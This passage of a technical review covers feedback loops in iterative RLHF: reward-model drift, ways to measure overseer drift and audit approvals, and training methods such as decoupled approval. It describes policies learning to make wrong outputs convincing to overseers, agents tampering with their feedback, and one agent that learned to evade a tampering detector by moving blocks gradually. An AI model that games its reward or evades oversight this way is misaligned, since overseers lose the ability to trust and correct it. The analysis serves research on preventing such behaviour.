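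The compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but it couldn't fix the runs that had gone most wrong. Wolf and colleagues suspect it might match or overtake restarting after more rounds, though four rounds are too few to tell.

### A mismatch that average scores hide

Two reward models can give the same average score even if one of them greatly overrates a few outputs. Those few matter most, because policy training makes the highest-scoring outputs more common. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 training steps.

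They first rescaled both sets of scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because a reward model that doubles every score or adds a constant still ranks policies in the same order. Then they computed the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If $r$ and $r'$ are two independent scores from the reward model, and $g$ and $g'$ two from the gold model, its square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')+\mathbb{E}\,k(g,g')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r,g),\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2\ell^2}.$$

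The function $k$ is 1 for equal scores and approaches 0 for scores far apart, with $\ell$ setting what counts as far. If the two distributions are identical, the three terms cancel.

For example, suppose the gold model gives half of the outputs a score of 1 and the other half −1, while the reward model gives a tenth of them a score of 3 and the rest −1/3. Both sets of scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. But with $\ell=1$, the squared MMD is about 0.28, because the reward model gives a few outputs very high scores and the gold model does not.

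In each round, the MMD fell early in policy training and rose again at large distances from the base policy, most steeply in the first round. The rise began after the policy had approached the outputs in the reward model's training data and started to move past them. Even in later rounds, when the two models' average scores had moved close together, the reward model's scores were distributed differently from the gold model's at these large distances.

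A low MMD does not guarantee that the reward model agrees with the gold model, because MMD does not depend on which output got which score. If half the outputs are correct, and the gold model scores correct outputs 1 and wrong ones −1 while the reward model does the opposite, the MMD is zero. In the experiments, reward models fitted only to the latest verdicts had a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but the policies trained on them earned lower gold scores than policies trained on reward models fitted to all the verdicts.

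### What a gold model cannot test

The gold model both gave the verdicts and measured success, so the overseer in this experiment was right by definition. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to write longer ones counts as improved. The human evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues approved more wrong answers after a single training run. With overseers like them, a reward model could match the verdicts better in every round while the share of correct answers stayed flat or fell.

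Only the policy factor in the four-part formula changed, because the instructions were fixed and the gold model's judgments didn't shift with exposure to the policy's style. The four rounds are good evidence that a reward model can stay accurate as the policy changes when the verdicts it is trained on are correct, but they don't test whether a policy can mislead the people who give those verdicts.

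### Updating the reward model without new verdicts

Some researchers have tried to save the cost of new human judgments by reusing the first batch. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) made an early attempt in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. They had a trained policy write ten answers to each instruction and grouped the answers that meant the same. If one group held at least half of the answers, they recorded an artificial judgment that an answer from that group beat one from outside it. They added these judgments to the human ones, refitted the reward model and retrained the policy from the base model. Human judges preferred the new policy's answers to a reference model's 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for standard training.

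The method treats the policy's most common answer as correct, so it labels an error the policy makes consistently as a winner. The artificial winners also averaged 510 characters against 449 for the losers, which could teach the reward model to favour length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) continues this line of work with small, repeated reward-model updates that use information from the current policy.

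*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) takes a different approach, keeping the original verdicts and changing how much each one counts. For a reward model too simple to fit the overseers' preferences exactly, the best fit depends on the mix of outputs, as it did for the single prediction for renamings and rewrites. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the first policy's outputs, and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's outputs. By definition,

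$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^\circ)\;\ge\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta^*).$$

More verdicts on the first policy's outputs only bring the estimate closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is why the paper calls it inconsistent.

The remedy is *importance weighting*, which multiplies the loss on each comparison by how much more often the current policy $\pi_i$ would produce that pair than the first policy $\pi_1$ did:

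$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_{\text{win}}\mid x)\;\pi_i(y_{\text{lose}}\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_{\text{win}}\mid x)\;\pi_1(y_{\text{lose}}\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy writes one of the answers twice as often as before and the other half as often, the weight is 1. If it writes both twice as often, the weight is 4. The ratio leaves out the overseers' verdict on the assumption that they would judge the same pair the same way under either policy. The correction therefore accounts for changes in what the policy writes but not in the overseers' standards.

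Raw weights become extreme for long texts. If the current policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as probable, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. A few comparisons would then dominate the fit. The paper's bound on the resulting error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight is 100 times as large, keeping the same bound takes roughly 10,000 times as many verdicts.

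In the language experiments, the researchers flattened the weights so strongly that little of the correction remained. They used

$$w'=\left(\frac{P_i}{0.9\,P_1+0.1\,P_i}\right)^{0.001},$$

where $P_i$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of the pair under the current and the first policy. This can never exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that the current policy would write a million times less often still counts 0.986. The probabilities of long texts can differ by much more than that, so the weights may still have had some effect, but the theoretical argument does not apply to weights this flat.

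The method nevertheless improved the results. On summaries of Reddit posts, a policy with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages of training, compared with 62.9% for standard training, according to a gold model and averaged over three seeds. The artificial verdicts of Lang, Huang and Li, which the researchers reimplemented, reached 57.1% on the same task, with large differences between seeds. A comparison with a single seed indicates where the gain came from:

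| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the optimiser and value estimates reset | 60.0% |
| Standard, with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the KL penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the gain, without changing the reward model. The remaining four points come from one run, and the results from three seeds varied by two or three points, so how much the weights contribute is uncertain.

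Continuing training from the latest policy worked here, although it failed for Wolf and colleagues. One likely reason is that the KL penalty's weight in most of these runs was at least 500 times as large as in theirs. Another is that the reward model learned from about 278,000 verdicts, while theirs learned from about a thousand. A gold model again served as the ground truth, so the experiment could not show whether small biases in human verdicts would build up along with the gains.

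### When retraining reinforces the reward model's errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can also make a reward model worse. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's outputs will soon be used to retrain it. If the reward model is too simple to correct its errors on those outputs without making others, retraining may not correct the policy.

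Gauthier and colleagues derive the term that ordinary training leaves out. In a simplified version with squared loss, where each output $y$ has a true value $U(y)$ that the overseer reports, the policy should maximise

$$r(y)-c\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. The squared length of the gradient indicates how far one training step on $y$ would move the score of $y$. Suppose an output scores 3 but is worth 1, the squared length is 2, and $c=0.5$. The corrected score is then $3-0.5\times2\times2=1$, so exploiting the error no longer pays.

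They first tested this on an artificial problem with a single best output, using a small neural network as the reward model. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy moved toward the best output and then drifted away from it, while the corrected policy reached it. Giving the reward model more capacity considerably improved ordinary training. The larger reward models also did better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

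A second test trained a language model of about a billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another model giving the verdicts. In each round the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the highest-scoring one. The researchers froze all but the last part of the reward model, which limited how well it could adapt. A separate model then judged the finished policies on 817 questions. Excluding ties, it preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 63% of comparisons. However, the corrected policy had used the model that gave the verdicts to help choose answers, and the ordinary policy had not. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model's own scores won 54.6%, which is only weak evidence of an improvement. The test compared only finished policies, so it doesn't establish that ordinary training made the model worse than it was at the start.

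The correction relies on $U$ being the true value. If overseers approve a convincing wrong answer that the reward model still scores lower than they do, $r-U$ is negative and the correction raises the answer's score. The policy would then be rewarded for outputs that train the next reward model to repeat the overseers' mistake. This follows from the formula, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test it. Rewarding a policy for its effect on future training is therefore safe only to the extent that the overseers' verdicts are reliable.

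### Habits that come with good answers

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, ran five rounds, keeping all verdicts and restarting the policy each time, the two choices that had worked best for Wolf and colleagues. They had built a starting policy whose better answers also tended to use a certain word that was irrelevant to their quality. The overseer preferred these answers for their quality, and the reward model learned to favour the word as well.

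The habit spread to nearly every answer in the first round and grew about as fast in the second and third. It grew more slowly in the fourth and was largely suppressed in the fifth, when answer quality also improved more slowly.

The habit faded because the new comparisons contained almost no information about it. Nearly every answer from the best policy had the habit by then, so both answers in a typical pair had it. In 41% of the first 5,120 comparisons, the winner had the habit and the loser lacked it. Each later round added 2,560 comparisons. If both answers had the habit in all of them, that share of the data would fall to about 14% by the fifth round. The overseer never rejected the habit, and the early verdicts that favoured it stayed in the data.

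Hahm and colleagues created the link between answer quality and the habit themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in all five rounds, but a survey with human judges found the same pattern in the first batch. Only the preferred answer had the habit in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 1.3%. People therefore chose answers with the habit much as GPT-4.1 did, though they judged only answers from the starting policy, not those from later rounds.

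## How to measure the drift

Suppose programmers' approval of a coding assistant's edits rises from 67% to 82% over a year. The assistant may be writing better code, but it may also have stopped attempting hard edits or learned to make wrong ones look convincing. The programmers may also have become more lenient. Cursor caught Composer's needless questions because it was monitoring how often responses contained edits, but this measure would not reveal an increase in convincing wrong edits.

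### False approvals and false rejections

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. She can approve a wrong output (a *false approval*) or reject a correct one (a *false rejection*). Let $A$ be the share of all outputs that are correct and approved, $F_A$ the share that are false approvals, and $F_R$ the share that are false rejections. The approval rate is $A+F_A$ and the share of correct outputs is $A+F_R$, so the *approval gap*, the difference between them, is

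$$(A+F_A)-(A+F_R)=F_A-F_R.$$

The gap between the share of outputs overseers approve and the share that are correct can be zero even when many of their verdicts are wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct and overseers approve 600, but 150 of the approved outputs are wrong. Then overseers also rejected 150 correct outputs, and 30% of their verdicts are mistaken.

A change in the gap can mislead as well. The invented policies below are the ones from the earlier discussion of framing, where each of the three changes raised approval from 50% to 60%:

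| Change in the policy | Correct outputs | False approvals | False rejections | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| More correct outputs | 75% | 7.5% | 22.5% | −15 points |
| Clearer correct outputs | 50% | 15% | 5% | +10 points |
| More convincing wrong outputs | 50% | 25% | 15% | +10 points |

The gap between the approval rate and the share of correct outputs can widen by ten points either because overseers recognise more of the correct outputs or because they fall for more of the wrong ones. A developer can calculate the gap easily by taking the approval rate from the log and the share of correct outputs from a separate sample. To count how often overseers reject correct outputs and approve wrong ones, she needs both a verdict and a gold label for each output. Maximum mean discrepancy doesn't match verdicts to gold labels output by output either.

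### Splitting a rise in approval

To find out what caused the rise from 67% to 82%, the developer can store a random sample of old cases with the old outputs and whatever the editor displayed. A year later, she runs the new policy on the same cases and has the current overseers judge the new outputs and re-judge the old ones, mixed together and without version labels.

| Cases | Outputs | Overseers | Approval | Change from the row above |
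|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Last year's | 67% | |
| Old | Old | Today's | 70% | 3 points from overseers' standards |
| Old | New | Today's | 74% | 4 points from outputs and framing |
| New | New | Today's | 82% | 8 points from the case mix |

More than half of the rise comes from the mix of cases. If the editor now puts a confidence label beside each edit, the developer can split the four points further by having some overseers judge the new outputs without the label. She can't isolate the effect of a confident tone this way, because the tone is part of the output.

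Economists have long used this kind of accounting. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces it to the 1973 Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits a difference in outcomes between groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part that remains when the characteristics are the same.

The order of the steps affects the split. Suppose today's overseers would approve 80% of the old policy's outputs on the new cases. If the developer changes the cases first, the cases account for ten points and the outputs for two. The new policy beats the old one by four points on the old cases but by two on the new ones, and neither figure is more correct. One compromise is to average over all orders, which attributes three points to the outputs and nine to the cases. This average is the *Shapley value*, which several of the methods reviewed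 in *ShapShift* (2026) use to attribute such changes.

With overseers as a third factor, a full average would need approval rates for all eight combinations of old and new. The developer can't collect three of them, because last year's overseers can't judge this year's outputs or cases. So the developer has to either put the change in overseers first, as in the table, or assume that this change would be equally large for any outputs.

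A company that can no longer run the old policy can still use its logs to compare approval on cases of the same kind. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's errors this way, using a shared distribution that contains only cases found in both periods. If programmers began asking for database migrations after the release, the old log has no verdicts on migrations. The method then attributes their effect on approval to a change in the case mix, even if the old policy would have handled them just as well.

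The stored cases lose their value if they leak into training. Overseers might then approve 79% of the new policy's outputs on those cases instead of 74%, and the same arithmetic would attribute nine points to the outputs and only three to the case mix. Training on all past verdicts worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, so a company has a good reason to reuse them all. It therefore needs to set the sample aside before anyone trains on the log, along with near-copies such as other requests about the same file. The cases also leak, more slowly, if the company repeatedly releases whichever candidate does best on them, since this selects for whatever is peculiar to those cases.

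### What a change in overseers' standards can mean

The three points from overseers do not show that the model made them more lenient, because they may have received new guidelines or the company may have hired different people. To separate these causes, the developer can give some overseers the old guidelines, and compare newcomers with people who have worked with the assistant for a year.

International school tests face a similar problem. TIMSS, which tests fourth- and eighth-grade students in mathematics and science, repeats some questions from one cycle to the next to measure trends. *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024) explains that the scoring guides for these questions must stay the same, and that TIMSS checks how reliably people score over time. For fourth-grade mathematics in 2019, TIMSS reported average agreement over time of 98% in Australia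 and 95% in Canada, but agreement on one question in Canada was only 76%. Overseers' standards could also shift for one kind of edit while the average barely changes.

The agreement rate also doesn't show which way verdicts changed. If today's overseers agree with 95% of the old verdicts, the other 5% may all be rejections that became approvals, which raises the approval rate by five percentage points. Or half may have changed in each direction, which leaves the approval rate unchanged. The developer should therefore count the two kinds of reversal separately.

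The comparison with a random group that keeps the old version is one way to find what caused the eight points from the case mix. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose another test, which replaces some of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. One group of cases gets one prediction and another group gets the opposite, and after a set period they swap. If cases in a group become more common whenever the group gets a particular prediction, the predictions are probably causing the drift.

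A code editor could label edits to test files "high confidence" for one week and all other edits the next, then check whether programmers' requests shift with the label. In simulations, this method detected drift more often when each period was longer, and less often when the model kept control of more of the cases. It reported drift in up to 20% of runs without any, despite a significance threshold of 1%, so a single detection is weak evidence.

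### Auditing cases that the model did not select

None of these comparisons measures how many approved outputs are wrong. To estimate that, a company needs an *audit*, in which people with more time or information than ordinary overseers check a sample of verdicts.

The cases used to measure drift should not depend on the model. For the coding assistant, the company could save unfinished files at random moments of the working day, whether or not the assistant displayed anything. Ideally, it would take them from programmers temporarily working without the assistant, because the assistant also influences what people start to write. A fixed list of cases is also independent of the model, but it gradually stops resembling current work.

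The company then runs the current policy on these cases and has its usual overseers judge the outputs under their usual conditions. Afterwards, auditors judge the same outputs without knowing the first verdict or which version of the model produced them. The auditors might have an hour instead of ten minutes, a full set of tests, or a record of whether the code still worked a month later.

An audit of the live log measures the share of approvals that are wrong in current use, while the independent cases indicate what that share would be if the hard cases came back. If the share is 5% in the log but 8% on the independent cases, the log probably contains easier cases.

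A persuasive output can mislead auditors too, even if they have more time. They are safer relying on evidence that the policy did not help produce, such as tests that someone wrote before seeing the output.

### How many approvals to audit

Suppose that 5% of approvals were wrong in the last audit and the developer wants to notice a rise to 8%. She uses the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting the rise if it is real. She then needs a little over 1,050 audited approvals in each round:

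$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.05\times0.95+0.08\times0.92\big)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}055.$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the power. The sum in the numerator measures the random variation in the two samples. The denominator is the square of the difference, so detecting a smaller change takes many more audited approvals. A rise from 5% to 6% requires about 8,150 per round.

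The developer should keep an early audit as a fixed baseline, because a gradual rise in errors is hard to detect from one round to the next. If wrong approvals increase by half a percentage point per round, a comparison of two successive rounds with 1,055 approvals each has only about an 8% chance of giving a significant result. After six rounds the total rise is three points, which a comparison with the first round would detect 80% of the time.

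The formula assumes that approvals are independent and auditors make no mistakes. But approvals from the same programmer tend to be similar. If each programmer contributes ten and their correlation is 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, to about 2,000. If approvals are independent but auditors miss a fifth of the wrong ones and wrongly object to 2% of the correct ones, they would report error rates of 5.9% and 8.2% instead of 5% and 8%, and the developer would need about 1,900 approvals per round. If the new outputs also mislead auditors more often than the old ones did, the auditors could miss the rise however large the sample.

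At 20 minutes each, 1,055 audits take about 350 hours. A company that trains a new version every few hours cannot run that many audits on each version, but it could run them once a month. It also needs a separate sample of rejected outputs to estimate false rejections, which matter if a policy is getting worse at explaining correct answers.

### Learning from logged predictions

Audits and repeated judgements are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the model's influence from ordinary logs. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this is possible. They want to know the average outcome for a case $x$ if someone set the model's prediction to $\hat y$:

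$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\big].$$

The symbol "do" marks an intervention. For the coding assistant, $M$ gives the chance that programmers accept a given edit if the editor shows a predicted acceptance of 90%, regardless of what the model would have predicted.

If the model always makes the same prediction for the same case, we cannot identify $M$ from the log. Suppose the editor displays 70% beside every renaming and programmers accept 70% of them. They may be ignoring the prediction, or their acceptance rate may be $0.35+0.5\,\hat y$, which also gives 70%. If the editor displayed 90% instead, they would accept 70% under the first explanation and 80% under the second. More data from renamings displayed with 70% would not show which explanation is right.

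Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect becomes identifiable under any of three conditions:

- The predictions contain some randomness. The log then reveals the effect of every prediction that the deployed model had some chance of making for that case.
- The model is more complicated than the direct relation between cases and outcomes, and the prediction's effect is additive and linear. If acceptance without a prediction depends on an edit's length along a straight line but the model's predictions follow a curve, any curvature in acceptance must come from the predictions.
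- The editor displays only a few distinct labels. Edits that fall just short of a "high confidence" label closely resemble those that just get one, so a jump in acceptance at the threshold reveals the label's effect. To extrapolate beyond the threshold, the developer must assume that the effects of the case and the label simply add up.

In simulations based on census data, a small amount of noise in the predictions was enough. When none of the conditions held, a model that used the logged predictions extrapolated worse than one that ignored them. A company can't tell from the log alone whether any of the conditions hold, so adding randomness deliberately is the safest choice. An editor could easily hide or alter its label for a random few percent of edits, though Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random predictions may harm users in areas such as lending.

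The results assume that the model does not change the mix of cases, that all of its influence passes through the logged prediction, and that a prediction about one case does not affect the outcome of another. A fixed list of prompts satisfies the first assumption, but live use usually does not. The second is plausible for a numerical label, but for the wording of an output, the log would have to record everything the overseer saw. Policies usually sample their outputs at random, which helps, but they rarely produce the same long answer twice.

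The last assumption fails when programmers form habits. A programmer who sees a hundred correct "high confidence" labels may accept the next one without reading the edit. The method would then describe how programmers currently respond to a label but not predict how they will respond after another year of using the assistant.

### Errors inherited from earlier rounds

Each fitted model contains some random error from its limited sample. In a retraining loop, that error affects the next round's data and so the next model as well. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how much uncertainty this adds. For a model with a single parameter, let $g$ be how far the next fit moves when the current parameter moves by one unit, and let $s^2$ be the variance from one round's sampling. The total variance then follows

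$$V_{t+1}=g^2\,V_t+s^2,$$

and if $g$ stays constant and lies between −1 and 1, it settles at $s^2/(1-g^2)$. In the example where the assistant displayed its predicted chance of acceptance, $g$ was 0.25, so the inherited error makes the standard error only 3% larger. With $g=0.9$, it becomes 2.3 times as large.

Hardt's two-step estimate gives the strength of the feedback in a linear loop, but without a margin of error. Gao and colleagues can estimate $g$ for more general loops. If they don't know how the data respond to the model, they collect extra data from slightly altered versions of the model. In a simulated lending market with strong feedback, their 95% intervals contained the true parameter in 94.7% of runs, compared with 88.8% for intervals that ignored the inherited error.

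The correction made almost no difference when feedback was weak, including in a test where a small program learned to choose between a language model's fast and slow modes based on which had produced the best of five answers. Repeated retraining still mattered in that test, because an interval calculated after a single fit contained the stable parameter in only 85% of runs.

The theory relies on the same conditions as the convergence theorem, which large reward models don't meet. It also requires fresh, independent data in every round, and verdicts from the same few overseers are not independent. The method needs one altered deployment per parameter, which is practical for the one to five parameters in these experiments but not for billions. A company could still apply it to a small model, for example one that predicts acceptance from an edit's length and type. The intervals would cover only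 sampling error in that model's parameters and would not show whether programmers were right to accept the edits.

### The more a model changes people, the less it learns about others

A company may test a new assistant on some of its users to estimate how well it will work for all of them. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how wrong such an estimate can be when the model changes the people in the trial. If $m$ of the $n$ people change in response to the model's predictions, the limit contains one term that shrinks as $n$ grows and another that increases with $m/n$. If the share of people who change stays the same, a larger trial reduces only the first term.

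Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. The theory guarantees with 95% probability that a refitted model's average loss on the whole population exceeds its training loss by no more than 0.3. The people who changed account for all but 0.01 of that bound. The guarantee is weak, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance of finding work has a loss of only 0.69. They present the example as an illustration because a real application would need records of past predictions.

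The worst case assumes that people in the trial behave as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. That is unlikely for overseers, so the actual error could be much smaller. The proofs also require the convergence theorem's conditions on the loss and the data, so they don't cover large networks or abrupt reactions to a displayed label.

Estimating how many overseers will change their verdicts after a release takes fewer assumptions than other parts of the analysis. A company can base the estimate on the share who did so in a trial, and can pool several rounds to make it more precise. If 30 of 1,000 overseers in the trial change their verdicts, the share in the population is below about 3.9% with 95% confidence. Pooling three such rounds lowers this limit to 3.5%, if the rounds are independent and the trial group is a random sample. Volunteers for a beta version would not be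 a random sample, since they may take to a new assistant faster than their colleagues.

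## Ways to weaken the loop

Once a coding assistant stops showing rewrites, programmers no longer judge them, so retraining may never bring them back. A company can prevent this by randomly selecting some of the cases that overseers judge. It can also change the data it trains on, remove the policy's incentive to influence its own feedback, or help overseers make fewer mistakes.

### Random review of cases

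For each case, the company sets a probability $e(x)$ that an overseer will judge the output. It keeps this probability above some minimum, whatever the policy prefers, and stores it with the verdict. When it trains the next model or calculates an approval rate, it counts each verdict $1/e(x)$ times, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. Let $R$ be 1 if the random draw selects the case and 0 if it does not. Since the draw does not depend on what the verdict would be,

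$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R}{e(x)}\,v\;\Big|\;x,v\right]=\frac{e(x)}{e(x)}\,v=v.$$

On average, the weighted verdicts therefore add up to the total the company would have got if overseers had judged every case.

Suppose the assistant writes 800 easy edits and 200 hard ones. Programmers would accept 70% of the easy edits and 20% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. The policy would display only the easy edits, but the editor also displays a random 5% of the hard ones:

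| Edits | Written | Displayed | Accepted | Weight | Weighted displays | Weighted acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 800 | 560 | 1 | 800 | 560 |
| Hard | 200 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | 562 | | 1,000 | 600 |

The raw acceptance rate is 562 out of 810, or 69%. The weighted rate is 600 out of 1,000, which is the correct 60%.

If the editor displays no hard edits, $e(x)$ is zero for them and the method fails, because the weight $1/e(x)$ is undefined and there are no verdicts to weight. The log then contains only 560 acceptances of 800 easy edits, so the overall acceptance rate could be anywhere from 56%, if programmers would reject every hard edit, to 76%, if they would accept every one. Collecting the same kind of log for another year would not narrow that range.

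The company has to know the probability that each case was reviewed, but not why some cases had a lower one. In the earlier example, a filter displayed only a quarter of suggestions after a rejection, which raised the observed acceptance rate from 35% to 44%. If the filter picked that quarter at random, weighting the verdicts on those suggestions by 4 restores the 35%, even if the next model has no record of the previous response.

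Large weights make the estimate noisy. One more acceptance among the ten hard edits would raise the weighted rate by two percentage points. If the editor displayed 50 hard edits instead, each would have a weight of 4, and one more acceptance would raise the rate by only 0.4 points. The extra displays interrupt programmers, but a busy product needs them for only a small fraction of requests. Displaying the edit for a random one in 10,000 of Tab's 400 million daily requests would supply 40,000 verdicts a day. A company that pays specialists to judge each output can afford far fewer random samples.

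Trying to save overseers' time can also leave some cases with no chance of review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes combining labels from AI raters and people. If a company accepts the AI's label whenever the AI is confident and sends people only the rest, people never see its confident mistakes. Sending people a random share of the confident cases as well would fix this.

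Random review cannot include contested questions that users have stopped asking. It also does not correct mistaken verdicts. If verdicts are weighted by the inverse of the probability that an edit was displayed, a programmer's mistaken approval of a convincing wrong edit with a 5% chance of display counts twenty times.

### Exploring with different models

Random review under one model does not show what data another model would lead to. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) studies how a company can find this out by deploying different models. It evaluates this approach by its *regret*, the total extra loss from deploying those models instead of the performatively optimal one.

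Their method saves deployments by reusing the data from each one. Once model $\theta$ is in use, the company can test any candidate $\theta'$ on the resulting data. If the distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive and the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the data, then

$$\big|\,\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta',D(\theta))\,\big|\;\le\;K\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

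Suppose a candidate has a loss of 0.30 on the current data and the right side is 0.04. Its performative risk is then at least 0.26. If the model in use has a performative risk of 0.20, the company can rule out the candidate without exposing anyone to it.

With enough deployments, the method approaches the performatively optimal model, even if the performative risk is an irregular function of the parameters. That model is a doubtful goal when the loss measures how well a model predicts verdicts, so the method better suits a company that computes its loss from gold labels.

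### Old verdicts, reference data and restarts

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues supported keeping old verdicts and restarting the policy from the base, and those by Wei and colleagues supported adding reference data. However, old verdicts go out of date, and in Hahm and colleagues' experiment they helped preserve an irrelevant habit. Restarting discards the policy's improvements along with its faults, and reference data are expensive to collect and can hold back welcome changes.

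None of these measures removes a mistake that overseers make in every round. Suppose they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. From 1,000 such comparisons, a reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, with a standard error of 0.06. Keeping the verdicts from four rounds halves the standard error but leaves the gap at 0.41. If training restarts from the base model, the same gap moves the policy in the same direction again. A heavier KL penalty reduces the effect of this gap, but it also reduces the effect of the overseers' correct preferences.

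Reference data can help if they come from people who do not share the overseers' mistake. If the usual overseers choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, and specialists who choose it only 10% of the time supply a share $g$ of the comparisons, the wrong answer wins $0.6-0.5\,g$ of all comparisons. The correct answer wins more than half once $g$ exceeds a fifth. But if the reference comparisons also come from the usual overseers, the wrong answer still wins 60% of the time at any $g$.

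### Decoupled approval

Cursor stopped rewarding broken tool calls after its staff noticed them, but this kind of repair depends on someone detecting the problem. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a training method that gives a policy no reason to tamper with its feedback, even if nobody can recognise tampering.

In this setup, a supervisor scores how good an action is, including its later consequences, so the policy only has to maximise the score for its next action. But the score can change before it reaches the training program. If the policy's last action led to state $s'$, the program records the true score plus an error $c_{s'}$, which is the same whatever action the supervisor was asked about.

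In ordinary training, the policy takes an action and learns from the recorded score for that same action. *Decoupled approval* separates the two:

1. In state $s$, the policy draws two actions independently from the same probabilities, an action $a$ to carry out and an action $k$ to ask about.
2. It carries out $a$, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The supervisor scores $k$, and the program records $\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$, where $\delta$ is the true score.
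4. Training makes $k$ more or less probable according to the recorded score. It does not use the score to adjust the probability of $a$.

Suppose an honest action deserves a score of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but carrying out the tampering action adds 5 to whatever score the program records next:

| Action carried out | Action asked about | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1 |
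| Honest | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 5 |

Ordinary training uses only the top and bottom rows, where tampering scores 5 and honesty scores 1. Decoupled training uses all four rows. If the policy picks each action half the time, questions about the honest action get an average score of 3.5 and questions about tampering get 2.5, so honesty correctly scores one point higher.

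The general proof is short. The average change to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The error $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$, which is independent of $k$, so its average factors out. The other factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible actions must continue to add up to one, so only the true scores remain.

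Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. Two blocks represented each feedback value by the distance between them, so the agent could change the value by moving a block. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded and true feedback ever differed by more than 10. The supervisor was a network trained beforehand on the true rewards:

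| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward actually earned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. But most of the drop from 78% came from replacing rewards with informed approval of one action at a time. An agent trained on approval without decoupling still moved blocks that lay on its way to the apples, but did not seek blocks out.

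A version that keeps a running estimate of each action's score also provides some evidence for inverse-probability weighting. It updates only the estimate for the action it asks about, so it divides each update by the probability of asking about that action. The agent tampered in 12% of episodes with this correction and 19% without it. These figures are averages over only two runs, but tampering rates in the approval-based methods varied by less than three percentage points between runs.

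The penalty for detected tampering failed even though the detector had caught every episode in which an earlier agent tampered. During training, the new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a model. More generally, a developer can keep some evidence out of the training signal and use it only for checks.

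### When an output raises its own score

Decoupled approval assumes that tampering affects the scores of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions are *self-aggrandising* and raise only their own scores. For example, a programmer who has seen several confidently commented edits might start to rate such edits more highly without changing how she rates other edits.

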